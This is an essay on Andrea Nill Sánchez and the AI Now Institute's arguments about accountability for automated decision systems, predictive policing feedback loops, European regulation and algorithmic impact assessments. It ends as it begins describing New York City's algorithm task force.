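# Andrea Nill Sánchez and the AI Now Institute on accountability for present AI harms

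## What Andrea Nill Sánchez and AI Now argued about AI harms

Andrea Nill Sánchez is a lawyer and communications specialist who was executive director of the AI Now Institute around 2019 and 2020. The institute, then at New York University (NYU), studies the effects of artificial intelligence on society. In those years its staff wrote mostly about software already in use, such as systems that police used to choose where to patrol, immigration officers to decide whom to detain, employers to set quotas and welfare agencies to cut benefits. They asked who is accountable when such a system makes a wrong decision, or when it works exactly as its owner wanted and still harms people. This focus on accountability separates them from researchers who worry first about what much more capable AI might do in the future.

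### Her career and the institute

Nill Sánchez came to AI accountability from advocacy. According to *Andrea Nill Sánchez*, her profile at the communications firm Raben, she began in public relations as a Spanish-language spokesperson for the United Food and Commercial Workers, a large American union. She founded a blog called Immigration Impact at the Immigration Policy Center, then covered immigration for ThinkProgress, a news site of the Center for American Progress Action Fund, according to Truthout's *Andrea Nill Sanchez*. She later attended Yale Law School, clerked for a federal judge in New York and did trial work at the litigation firm Keker, Van Nest & Peters, where her clients included a Guatemalan asylum applicant with three children and a prisoner trying to reform California's parole system. After AI Now, she ran communications for the Justice Lab at Columbia University before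 moving to Raben.

Raben credits her with helping to "drive narrative change" at AI Now about the effects of AI, particularly on communities of color. That sounds more like a communicator's job than a researcher's, which probably explains why so few of her own words on AI have been published. The profile gives no dates for the post. An AI Now report of December 2019 lists her as an author. The Next Web's *Predictive policing systems are flawed because they replicate and amplify racism* (2020) identifies her as executive director when she testified to the European Parliament about crime-forecasting software in February 2020, and a Latino Rebels notice still gave her that title on 29 March. These sources don't establish the month she started or left.

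Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute, and NYU celebrated its launch in November 2017. Six of the university's schools supported it and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a partner, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. It was set up to study how AI affects people and their civil rights as it spreads into fields like healthcare and law. Both founders then worked in the industry they went on to criticize, Crawford at Microsoft and Whittaker at Google. Whittaker left Google in 2019. The institute has been independent of NYU since mid-2022 and takes no corporate money. Its current co-executive directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, both wrote the 2019 report with Nill Sánchez.

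### What accountability requires

Accountability, in the sense that fits AI Now's work, means that an identifiable person or body has to explain a decision, face a challenge to it and put right the harm it did. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) described the case of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who signed up for a state disability program in Arkansas in 2008. A nurse assessed her and allotted her 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 the state's assessor used a laptop and an automated decision system, meaning software that makes or informs decisions about people, which calculated that she should get 32 hours. Nobody told Dobbs why, and she had no chance to comment or ask for a reassessment.

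The state would have owed Dobbs disclosure that software now set her hours and of the rules it followed, but the algorithm was proprietary, so the rules were a trade secret. She also needed an explanation of her own case, since she could not have learned from the general formula which of her answers had cost her 24 hours of care a week. Then she needed a way to challenge the number before someone with the power to change it. The assessor who came to her door may well have had no such power. Whittaker and colleagues observed that front-line workers under these systems often become intermediaries who pass on decisions they cannot alter. Finally, she needed a remedy, which would have meant restoring her hours and some redress for the time she had gone without them. Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyer Kevin De Liban counted hundreds of people with similar cuts, sued the state and won a ruling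 that the new program was erroneous and unconstitutional, though much of the damage had been done by then.

A public body can meet one of these demands without meeting the next. The Houston school district used a vendor's system to score teachers and help decide which ones to promote or fire. The district held all the underlying data, but none of its employees could explain or reproduce the scores. When the teachers sued, the vendor fought to keep its methods secret. The judge ruled that using the system this way could violate the teachers' constitutional right to due process, and the district settled and stopped using the software.

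The courts helped in both cases, but they acted late and only for people who had found lawyers. The people most exposed to such systems are often the least able to contest them. Whittaker and colleagues granted that a human assessor may be biased or reason badly, but argued that one assessor's mistakes stay within one caseload, while a flaw in the software affects everybody in the program. Crawford and Whittaker gave an extreme example in their opening talk at the institute's 2019 symposium, printed in AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019). Michigan installed a system called MiDAS to catch benefit fraud and dismissed its whole fraud-detection division. They said MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time and falsely accused more than 40,000 residents.

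A harder objection is that the software was not the real cause of the cuts. Whittaker and colleagues themselves wrote that agencies often buy these systems to save money under pressure from austerity policies, and a state that wants to spend less on home care can do so without software. This seems right, but on balance it strengthens the case for accountability. A legislature that votes to cut everyone's hours has to defend the vote, whereas when the same cut is made through a formula, each claimant sees only her own hours, and it takes a legal aid office to notice the pattern.

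### Her own statements on work and immigration

Nill Sánchez made a related argument about private employers in comments to Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, for an article about software that draws up work schedules. The AI Now Institute lists the article under 24 February 2020. In a passage that the institute reposted, she said that the inner workings of these systems were "largely shrouded in corporate secrecy," and that this gave corporations more power at the expense of workers and the public. She said that secrecy was structural across the AI industry, that it kept outsiders from finding out how far companies were using the technology, and that it "hinders redress, oversight, and regulation."

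The first half of this is about bargaining. Suppose a cashier's hours drop from one week to the next. She can't tell whether the program reacted to a sales forecast, the availability form she filled in, or a setting her manager changed, so she doesn't know what to ask for or whom to ask. Her employer is in a much better position to find out. The second half is about the state. A labor inspector will struggle to police a practice that no company has to report.

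In 2018, her colleagues had already asked vendors to waive trade secrecy, but only for software that governments buy. Public bodies are easier to challenge because they are bound by the constitutional guarantee of due process, which the Houston teachers could invoke. A cashier at a private chain has no such claim against her employer. Nill Sánchez's comment therefore extends to workplaces where secrecy does more damage, though her remarks don't include a remedy. Openness alone would not be enough, because a company could publish its scheduling rules and keep applying them to people who cannot afford to quit.

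Even less of what Nill Sánchez said about immigration is on record. She was Julio Ricardo Varela's guest on Latino Rebels Radio in March 2020. Latino Rebels' *Artificial Intelligence and Immigrant Communities* (2020) describes the subject as the use and misuse of AI in immigration enforcement, but includes no transcript or summary of her argument. Her colleagues' views are clearer. Whittaker and colleagues reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports immigrants, had modified its own risk assessment algorithm until it recommended detention for every person in custody. The harm came from the agency's change to the tool rather than from bad statistics, and the tool's only possible answer still looked like an individual assessment.

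Nearly all of Nill Sánchez's personal record on AI consists of a comment to a reporter, a radio conversation and her testimony to the European Parliament. The full argument is in joint reports from 2018 and 2019. She did not sign the 2018 report and was one of sixteen authors on the 2019 report, so they show the position of the institute she directed and spoke for, not necessarily her individual opinions.

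### The institute's case

The central term for that position, the "accountability gap," came from Whittaker and colleagues. They meant the growing distance between the people who build and profit from AI and the people most likely to be harmed by it, and the lack of a settled answer about who is responsible when a system does harm. They blamed weak regulation, a highly concentrated industry, poor governance inside companies, and engineers who were culturally distant from the people their systems were used to judge. They thought ethics codes were not closing the gap because companies rarely gave them any means of enforcement. They wanted stronger regulators for each sector, with the Federal Aviation Administration as one model, and doubted that a single national AI safety body could have enough expertise in health, schools and courts.

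A year later, in *AI Now 2019 Report*, Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019) described the gap as a problem of power. They wrote that AI was widening inequality by "placing information and control in the hands of those who already have power." In rough outline, employers and government agencies buy these systems to judge other people, and as the buyers they choose the goal, which is often to save money. Information then flows one way. A warehouse operator knows each worker's pace, but the worker doesn't know how the operator set the quota. When the system makes a mistake, the person it judged suffers the harm and also has to discover the mistake and find the means to fight it.

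Their clearest evidence came from the workplace. Amazon warehouse workers had injured themselves trying to meet quotas set by AI systems, and those who fell behind lost their jobs, according to Vice's *Workers need to unionize to protect themselves from algorithmic bosses*, an article on the report. Gig workers sought help from the Red Cross and churches over the holidays after companies changed the algorithms that set their pay. Crawford and colleagues recommended that workers have the right to contest such decisions and to agree collectively on safe, fair and predictable standards, and that unions be free to organize without retaliation. This recommendation fills a gap in Nill Sánchez's remarks on scheduling. If the problem is that one side holds both the information and the control, publishing the information addresses only the first, and bargaining is a way to address the second.

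Critics of a technology naturally collect cases in which it went wrong. These cases are good evidence that employers use software in this way and that workers have trouble resisting it, but much weaker evidence that AI had made a whole society less equal by 2019. Showing that would require comparing wages and job security with and without the software across many firms, including those where nothing newsworthy happened.

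Crawford and colleagues gave different arguments for restricting affect recognition and facial recognition. Affect recognition is software that is supposed to read emotions or personality from a face. They wanted regulators to ban it from important decisions, such as hiring, insurance pricing and the assessment of patients' pain, because its scientific basis is contested. Much of that basis comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that a few basic emotions show on every face in the same way, which Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists have rejected. For facial recognition, which identifies people, they asked for a moratorium. They wanted governments and businesses to stop using it in areas like policing, schools and employment until researchers had fully studied the risks and adequate regulation was in place, and they wanted the affected communities to have the power to refuse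 it.

Part of the case against facial recognition was that it made errors. Whittaker and colleagues cited an ACLU test in which Amazon's Rekognition compared members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and wrongly matched 28 of them. They put the error rate at nearly 40% for non-white members and 5% for white ones. The first figure can't be right, because Congress had about a hundred non-white members, and 40% of them would be more than 28. The ACLU had actually found that people of color, about a fifth of Congress, made up nearly 40% of the false matches. They were still around two and a half times as likely as white members to be wrongly matched.

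But the institute's argument doesn't depend on the error. Crawford had written that these systems are "dangerous when they fail, and harmful when they work," and she and Whittaker argued in their 2019 talk that even a perfectly accurate system would do the most harm to the people whom police already watch and arrest most. Anyone who believes accurate identification mostly helps to solve crimes will think the moratorium gives up a lot, and this disagreement is more about policing than software. Crawford and colleagues didn't set a test for when the risks would count as fully studied, so a government that adopted their wording could keep the moratorium permanently or lift it after one favorable review.

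For the same reason, they demanded that research on bias go beyond technical fixes, which adjust a model until its results satisfy some mathematical definition of fairness, such as equal rates across racial groups. Whittaker and colleagues gave two examples from Boston of what such fixes can miss. The city adopted an algorithm to assign pupils to good schools closer to home, hoping also to increase integration. Commutes got shorter but integration fell, partly because the good schools were unevenly spread across the city, which no assignment rule could change. A second algorithm, for school start times, was meant to help students of color, who often had inconvenient hours and long bus rides. Civil rights groups opposed it because parents with inflexible jobs could not rearrange their days around the new times, and the city dropped the plan. The city had not asked the parents first, a step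 the institute wanted included in algorithmic impact assessments, its proposed public reviews of such systems.

Crawford and colleagues could point to a biometric privacy law that already worked, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It lets individuals sue a private company over almost any unauthorized collection or use of data such as faceprints. The researchers urged other states to copy the law and extend it to government. Of all their proposals, this one comes closest to guaranteeing a remedy, because an injured person can go to court without waiting for a regulator to act.

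Under this view, bias, surveillance, labor and civil rights are connected, as Amazon's business shows. Amazon sold facial recognition to police, ran warehouses where workers had to meet quotas, and promoted its Ring doorbell cameras through partnerships with more than 400 police departments. Its cloud service also powered the case-management system that the data company Palantir built and ICE used to profile and track immigrants. Crawford and Whittaker connected problems that a specialist in fairness metrics and a labor lawyer would each see only in part. They saw one company with interests in all of them, and people subject to the systems who could neither inspect nor refuse them.

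An explanation this broad can make every tool look alike. When New Jersey replaced much of its cash bail with algorithmic risk scores in 2017, the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell. Whittaker and colleagues reported this decline along with advocates' worry that racial disparities in the scores persisted. A general account of power does not show whether the scores contributed to the decline or whether the move away from cash bail would have achieved as much without them. Answering that requires looking at New Jersey's courts in particular.

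## Predictive policing and the problem of biased police data

Nill Sánchez made her most detailed public argument about AI on 20 February 2020, when she testified to the European Parliament's civil liberties committee about predictive policing, which applies algorithms to past data to forecast where crime may occur, or who may commit it or be its victim. The Parliament's hearing notice, *MEPs to look into Artificial Intelligence in criminal law on Thursday*, lists speakers from the Council of Europe, a UN crime research institute and the EU's data protection supervisor, along with academics and civil society groups.

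In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *EU Parliament Told Predictive Policing Software Relies On Dirty Data*, Nill Sánchez said police records reflect "police practices and policies—not actual crime rates," because officers have great discretion over what they record and whom they overlook. If a department spends years stopping people in one neighborhood without good reason, the neighborhood builds up a long record, and software trained on that record forecasts more crime there. She warned that the spread of such systems risked "replicating and amplifying" corrupt and illegal policing. The claim that they make such policing worse is stronger than the claim that they continue it, and needs its own evidence.

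She also told the committee that no current technology could solve the problem, according to The Next Web. She concluded that these systems "will never be safe" until governments reform the criminal justice system they are built on. As a first step, she wanted agencies to carry out algorithmic impact assessments before adopting such tools.

### The study behind the testimony

She told the committee that the evidence came from her colleagues. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) used "dirty data" to mean police data made inaccurate, skewed or biased by flawed, biased or unlawful policing. Their examples range from drugs planted on innocent people to crime statistics that commanders manipulated to make them look good. They searched public documents for American jurisdictions where police were using or developing a predictive system during the same period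 as corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing documented by a government investigation, court order or settlement. They found thirteen, including New York, Chicago, Seattle and Ferguson, Missouri.

In nine of the thirteen jurisdictions, data from the period of bad policing was available to train or inform the system. Richardson and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was true of the other four. They wrote that the overlap in the nine presented "at least some risk" that illegal and biased practices would influence the systems. Nill Sánchez told Parliament that they had found "a high risk" in all nine, but the study used language that strong only about particular places.

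Chicago was the clearest example. From 2012 its police used versions of a Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting or homicide, as victim or offender. The inputs included a person's gang affiliation, their arrests for violence, weapons and narcotics, and how often they had been shot or assaulted. Federal investigators found that Chicago police engaged in a pattern of unconstitutional force over much of the same period, and that it fell disproportionately on Black and Latino residents. When the city released the data in 2017, the list held 398,684 people, and 56% of Chicago's Black men under thirty had a score.

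Nill Sánchez said that the list included innocent people whom police had wrongfully stopped and arrested. This is plausible, because the score counted arrests rather than convictions. But Richardson and colleagues cited an analysis which found that more than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime, so those people weren't listed because of a wrongful arrest of their own.

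The New Orleans evidence is more circumstantial. The Justice Department had found unlawful stops and arrests there, and a disparity in youth arrests too large to be explained entirely by differences in offending. In 2012 the city signed a contract with Palantir without the knowledge of the public or key officials. The company's system drew on police reports, field interview cards and calls for service. According to city documents, the people it identified as victims and perpetrators were overwhelmingly young, Black and male, the group that police had targeted. Richardson and colleagues took this as a sign that biased police data had contaminated the system, but accepted that there could be other explanations. One is that most of the victims really were young Black men, in which case unbiased data would have produced the same description. The city cancelled the contract in 2018 after a public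 backlash over its secrecy.

In 2013, a federal court found that the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had stopped and detained Latino drivers unconstitutionally. The sheriff had no known predictive system, but four cities in the county had used or tested one, and some of them shared data with his office. Mesa, one of the four, bought software from PredPol, a leading vendor, in 2016. Outsiders could not establish whether the sheriff's records went into it, and Richardson and colleagues reported no current evidence of dirty data in any of the four cities' systems. Their introduction counts Maricopa among the nine jurisdictions, but their appendix marks the evidence for it as "Unclear."

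The nine cases range from a system that certainly used suspect arrest records to a county where the link is only possible. The study measured exposure to suspect data but did not compare any system's forecasts with an independent record of crime, so it can't show how biased the forecasts were. And because the researchers chose places already known for bad policing, the figure of nine out of thirteen can't be applied to police departments in general. The finding is still serious for the thirteen, since none of the legal agreements that Richardson and colleagues reviewed restricted the later use of data from the unlawful period. A court could therefore order a department to stop making illegal arrests but leave the records of past ones in the software.

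### How a feedback loop works

New data often can't correct contaminated records because of a feedback loop, in which a system's predictions shape the data it uses to make its next ones.

Two hypothetical districts, A and B, each have 100 offences per week. The police have 100 patrols and, for historical reasons, send 60 to A and 40 to B. Each pair of patrols discovers one offence, so they record 30 in A and 20 in B that week. The table gives the split of patrols between A and B under four rules for using those records.

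| How the police assign next week's patrols | Start | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to discoveries | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| All to the district with more discoveries | 60/40 | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| In proportion to discoveries plus victim reports (30 in each district) | 60/40 | 55/45 | 52/48 |
| The same, but residents of B report only 15 | 60/40 | 63/37 | 65/35 |

The first rule replicates the mistake forever without amplifying it, and each week's records seem to confirm it. The second rule amplifies the mistake at once, and since nobody patrols B any more, crime there never enters the records. Victim reports help because they don't depend on where the patrols went. With 30 reports from each district, the split moves back toward 50/50.

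In the last row, if people in B distrust the police and report half as much, the split drifts toward two to one, the ratio of the reports. The error then comes from the public's reporting habits instead of the department's habits. The Justice Department had warned of something similar in Maricopa, where a "wall of distrust" made victims and witnesses less willing to come forward. The error can also run in the opposite direction. Richardson and colleagues cited a New York study in which complaints rose faster in lower-income communities of color where many white residents had moved in.

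Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the idea in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national survey with a synthetic population matching the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. In a second run, they assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime wherever they went, and the algorithm assigned a steadily higher probability to crime being concentrated in the places it had already picked.

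PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. A company spokesman told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that the company left drug crimes out because police can enforce drug laws selectively. PredPol thus accepted that selective enforcement can bias predictions but denied that this affected its product. The Oakland work is therefore good evidence of what this kind of algorithm does with discretionary arrests, but not of what PredPol's customers saw on their maps.

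Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics. They modeled police records as an urn of colored balls, one color for each district. Drawing a ball decides where the officer goes that day, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same color goes in. Write $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the number of balls and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ for the chance of finding a crime on a visit. The probability that the next new ball belongs to A is

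$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}$$

when it ought to be $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$. The past counts get into the answer. If the two districts have equal crime, the long-run split is a random draw whose odds depend on the starting counts, so the system never learns that they are equal. If they differ even slightly, say 10% against 11%, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the second district. That district does have more crime, but nothing like enough to justify leaving the other one without police.

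Adding victim reports reduced the error in this model but did not remove it when crime rates differed. Ensign and colleagues corrected it by drawing a second ball after each discovery and recording the crime only if the colors differed. The chance of recording a crime in A is then proportional to $n_A\lambda_A n_B$, and in B to $n_B\lambda_B n_A$, so the past counts cancel out. In practice, if police spend 90% of their time in one district, the software discards 90% of the crimes they discover there. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm and Oakland data, the corrected forecasts settled around the true ratio.

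This correction answers only part of Nill Sánchez's claim that no technical repair exists. It adjusts for where police looked, but assumes that what they recorded there was true and that discoveries and reports both track real crime. Ensign and colleagues warned that it might not work without this assumption. No weighting scheme can identify planted drugs or recover crimes that officers misclassified, such as the roughly 14,000 serious assaults that the Los Angeles police recorded as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. Nill Sánchez was probably right about falsified and missing records, but her claim was too broad in covering feedback from uneven patrols.

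### Evidence from the field

Simulations can't show what happens when police officers use the predictions on patrol. The best experiment on this took place in Los Angeles between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analyzed its arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day, officers in three police divisions received a map with twenty boxes, 500 feet on each side, to patrol in their spare time on duty. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a crime analyst picked them on the others. The officers didn't know which had picked them. The predictions covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

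The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attributed the increase to the algorithm's choice of places with more crime, and arrests per crime were indeed unchanged in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

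Two of the three authors had founded PredPol, as the published version disclosed. Random assignment makes that less worrying, and they were candid about what they had not tested. They counted arrests but not stops or searches. They compared the algorithm with analysts, so if both were equally biased, the trial would have found no difference. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same streets, so any bias that built up slowly in the records could have affected both. The result counts against the claim that this sort of software makes arrests more unequal than analysts do, at least when its forecasts rest on reported thefts and burglaries. It is much weaker evidence about long-run feedback, and no evidence about lists of people.

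The main evidence on police lists of high-risk people is the research institute RAND's evaluation of the 2013 pilot of Chicago's list. The pilot named 426 people as at the highest risk of gun violence and let local commanders decide what to do about them. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions Put Into Practice*, compared them with similar people who weren't on the list. Those on it were no more or less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find leads in unsolved cases.

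Without random assignment, unmeasured differences between the groups could explain part of this. But the finding also fits the explanation that police treated a list meant to protect people as a list of suspects, which could have happened even if the statistics were sound. Lum and Isaac described Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record who was on an early version of the list. In 2013, a police commander visited him to warn him against committing further crimes. The visit was supposed to prevent violence, but it gave him no obvious way to contest the forecast behind it. RAND did not measure racial bias, so its study supports Nill Sánchez's concern about harm more than her explanation of it.

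*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), a later investigation by The Markup, compared 23,631 crime predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the police department's crime reports. PredPol, since renamed Geolitica, had made the predictions between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. For burglary, the rate was 0.1%. The reporters examined only predictions for places that police had not patrolled, so deterrence by officers can't explain the misses.

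Crime in any one small area on any one shift is rare, so even a useful forecast will usually be wrong. Judging this one would require knowing how often a random box, or one chosen by an experienced sergeant, would have been right. Al-Sibai reports in Futurism that Plainfield was also the only one of 38 departments to supply data. The figure does show that a Plainfield officer could infer little about people from their presence in a flagged location, and that an officer who treated the box as grounds for suspicion would have been mistaken almost every time.

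Defenders of these systems reasonably reply that officers and analysts are biased too. The Markup (2021) reported that PredPol's founders made this argument about the Los Angeles data. Lum and Isaac acknowledged that human analysts had often used the same records, with discriminatory results. Without the software, police would still have those records, and someone would still have to decide where to send patrols. The dirty-data argument applies as much to a paper map with pins in it as to an algorithm. Brantingham and colleagues asked whether police would be negligent if they ignored an accurate forecast for fear of bias.

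Lum and Isaac answered that software makes policing less accountable. A police chief who sends patrols to a neighborhood can be made to justify the decision, but software moves it into a system that looks neutral and that few people understand. This objection is fair for secret software but weaker for an algorithm that a department publishes and a court can examine. It also depends on police chiefs having had to justify themselves before, and the record in Chicago and New Orleans gives little reason to think they did. The case against predictive policing is strongest for systems that score individuals or learn from discretionary arrests. It is much weaker for maps based on reported burglaries, where a better objection may be that they don't work well enough to be worth buying.

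### European rules since the testimony

In 2021, members of the European Parliament approved a report from the civil liberties committee that opposed the use of AI to predict criminal behavior, according to Fair Trials' *MEPs approve report opposing predictive AI*. A draft of the resolution (European Parliament, 2021) cites the February 2020 hearing among its background documents. This shows that the hearing was part of the process, but not that Nill Sánchez's testimony changed anyone's vote. The resolution was a political statement and did not bind police forces.

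The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does bind them. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity, and the ban does not cover forecasts about places. Fair Trials' *European Parliament committees support ban on predictive policing and criminal justice AI* reported that Parliament's committees had made the same distinction during the negotiations.

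European law distinguishes between predictions about people and predictions about places because a score attached to a named person conflicts with the presumption of innocence in a way that a box on a map does not. But the research on feedback loops, including the work on Oakland and the urn model, is about places. The law therefore bans some of the systems that resemble Chicago's list, but not the place-based systems that the mathematical work on runaway feedback describes.

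*New Technology, Old Injustice* (Ferris and Lyall, 2025), a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, described continued use of both kinds. According to *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems* (Wahl, 2025), the Statewatch report drew on research in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain, and also covered video surveillance and police databases. Statewatch concluded that the systems led to racial and socio-economic profiling and called for prohibition. It had campaigned for a ban before the Act passed, so it was not a neutral observer. Its report appeared in June 2025, only a few months after the prohibition took effect, which was too soon to judge whether the ban was working. The report's most relevant finding for enforcement is that police often used these systems without telling the people concerned. Someone who doesn't know that the police have scored her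 can't complain that the score was illegal.

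## Algorithmic impact assessments and openness in government

Nill Sánchez wanted police agencies to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) as a "first step". According to her testimony, as quoted by Techdirt, the agency would assess the system's likely effects on fairness, justice and bias, arrange a meaningful external review, give the public notice and a chance to comment, and provide stronger ways to challenge unfair or harmful effects.

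The list came almost word for word from her colleagues' paper *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), which proposed five elements for public agencies of every kind. Crawford and Whittaker were two of its four authors. Nill Sánchez merged two of the elements, notice and comment. More importantly, the paper made governments responsible for providing a means of challenge, while her summary made it part of the agency's own assessment. A police department can hold a comment period on its own initiative, but it usually takes a legislature to give residents a right to sue the department.

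### One system from purchase to renewal

Suppose a city welfare agency wants software that scores every benefit claim for likely fraud and sends the highest-scoring claimants to investigators. Under the 2018 framework, the assessment begins before the agency signs a contract. The agency can then reject the software at the least cost, and elected officials and residents can press it to do so while the city has no money at stake. Reisman and colleagues wanted the same review for technology that a city acquires in other ways. The New Orleans police, for example, had paid nothing for Palantir's platform, and Seattle's police had acquired a surveillance drone through a federal grant.

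The agency then publishes, in a fixed order, its definition of an automated decision system, a description of the fraud software and how staff will use it, its self-assessment, and a plan for giving outside researchers access. In the self-assessment, staff might test whether the software flags people with irregular wages more often because their reported income keeps changing. They would also have to talk to claimants and explain why the system would do their communities more good than harm. That is hard to show for a fraud detector, since most of the savings go to the city's budget and most of the mistakes harm claimants.

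Whoever writes the self-assessment also decides what to count. In *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report for the research institute Data & Society, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argued that the "impacts" in an assessment are measures constructed by the assessors, which can differ from the harms people suffer. The welfare agency might count wrongful investigations but not the claimants who gave up their benefits because an investigation frightened them. Reisman and colleagues knew of a similar failure in environmental law. An official assessment of a highway in Corpus Christi, Texas, had missed that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighborhood, and the residents won a multi-million-dollar settlement. The framework relies on public comment to catch such omissions.

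During the comment period, legal aid lawyers could describe the clients who had dropped their claims, and researchers could ask to examine the software before its launch. The agency doesn't have to act on any of this. Outsiders can stop the system only at the next stage, the due process challenge. If the agency still refuses to fix a problem, they can complain to an oversight body or a court, for example that the agency overlooked an important risk or let the vendor block access with excessive secrecy claims.

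Reisman and colleagues also wanted to give challengers a much larger power, to block a system that "fails to benefit affected communities." A judge can tell whether an agency skipped a step, but the framework contains no standard for deciding whether honest claimants gain from a fraud detector. Its main model, the environmental impact statement that US federal agencies must write for major projects, doesn't supply one either. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law behind these statements forbids uninformed decisions, but not unwise ones. Reisman and colleagues credited the statements with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values, but granted that they had not solved environmental degradation. An AIA on the same legal footing would let the welfare agency start using its software even after admitting that it falsely accuses one claimant in ten.

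Outside researchers get access once the software is running, perhaps within six months. They would probably need a record of its past decisions, because bias often shows up only across many cases. Reisman and colleagues pointed out that an explanation of one street stop in New York would not have revealed that over 80% of the people stopped were Black or Latino men. The researchers can publish what they find but can't switch the software off. A renewed assessment, for example every two years, gives opponents another chance to comment and sue, though a minimal update is enough if little has changed.

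Reisman and colleagues worried that outside auditing would become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, and that in-house auditors might become too close to the agencies they checked. They suggested that legislation could fund an independent oversight body, like an inspector general's office.

### Definitions and trade secrets

These stages begin only if the agency accepts that its software is an automated decision system. Reisman and colleagues would let each agency write its own definition, which the public could dispute. An overly broad definition would require the agency to assess even a spell-checker, while an overly narrow one may leave out the system that assigns children to schools. They noted that EU data protection law defines profiling in terms of individuals, so its definition would miss software that forecasts crime by location.

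Two years later, Kak, Richardson and Dobbe (2020), in *Submission to the European Commission on “White Paper on AI”*, proposed defining these systems by their effects on people's opportunities, liberties and safety instead of by their technical methods. This seems better, since someone can lose benefits because of a spreadsheet as well as a neural network. But an agency would then need some idea of a system's effects before it could decide whether to investigate those effects.

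Vendors can also keep software closed by claiming trade secrecy. Reisman and colleagues doubted that such claims could reasonably cover a system's existence, its purpose or the results of the agency's own assessment. At minimum, they wanted contracts to require vendors to waive secrecy over testing, validation and unequal effects on different groups. Researchers often need only the inputs, the outputs and simple information about the algorithm, so a vendor could let them test for bias without handing over its source code. In comments to New York City officials, the AI Now Institute (2019) added that there was often no evidence that legitimate inspection posed any competitive risk.

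Governments have their own reason for secrecy, since people may game a system once they understand it. This is a serious objection to disclosing how fraud software works. If the agency reveals that three changes of address in a year raise a claimant's score, fraudsters will stop at two. Giving named researchers access is a reasonable compromise, because they can measure the errors without publishing the rules, but a person flagged by the software still cannot check her own case. By 2020, Kak and colleagues wanted agencies to refuse to buy any system whose vendor used secrecy to prevent independent validation, public review or legal challenge.

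### Whether an assessment can end in refusal

Nill Sánchez's position on impact assessments is in tension with her statement that predictive policing would never be safe without reform of the criminal justice system. An assessment implies that some systems may pass, but if she is right, a police department in an unreformed system knows before it starts that a predictive policing tool would fail.

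The two statements are consistent if an assessment can end in a decision not to use the system, and her colleagues' texts support this reading. Reisman and colleagues wrote that AIAs should help communities determine "where – or if" a system's use is acceptable, and thought that an assessment in New Orleans might have led the city to reject Palantir's software. Four months after her testimony, Kak and colleagues took a firmer position. They said an agency must not enter an assessment already committed to using the system, and must be able to stop when it can't sufficiently reduce the risks or when the affected community's concerns remain unresolved. They also listed predictive policing among the uses for which governments should consider moratoria.

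In her own published remarks, Nill Sánchez didn't say that a bad assessment should block a purchase, though calling the AIA a first step suggests that she expected more to follow. She probably saw it as a minimum for police forces that were going to consider these tools anyway. It would at least give residents evidence to use in arguing against the tools.

The danger is that a department completes all four elements and then cites them as proof that its system is acceptable. *Human Rights and Algorithmic Impact Assessment for Predictive Policing*, a legal study, treats the AIA as a practical tool to mitigate the risks of predictive policing. That is a natural use for an AIA, but it differs greatly from Nill Sánchez's view that the systems can't yet be safe. Someone who shares her view has good reason to ask for a moratorium and to reserve AIAs for systems whose merits are uncertain.

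### New York City's task force and its aftermath

New York City had an early chance to try these ideas. In August 2017, council member James Vacca introduced a bill to make agencies publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city. Officials objected that this would create security risks and let people game the systems. A later draft instead required a public list of systems. In December, the council voted 47 to 0 for a version that dropped the list too and only created a task force, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a "shadow report" that AI Now published as an alternative to the official account.

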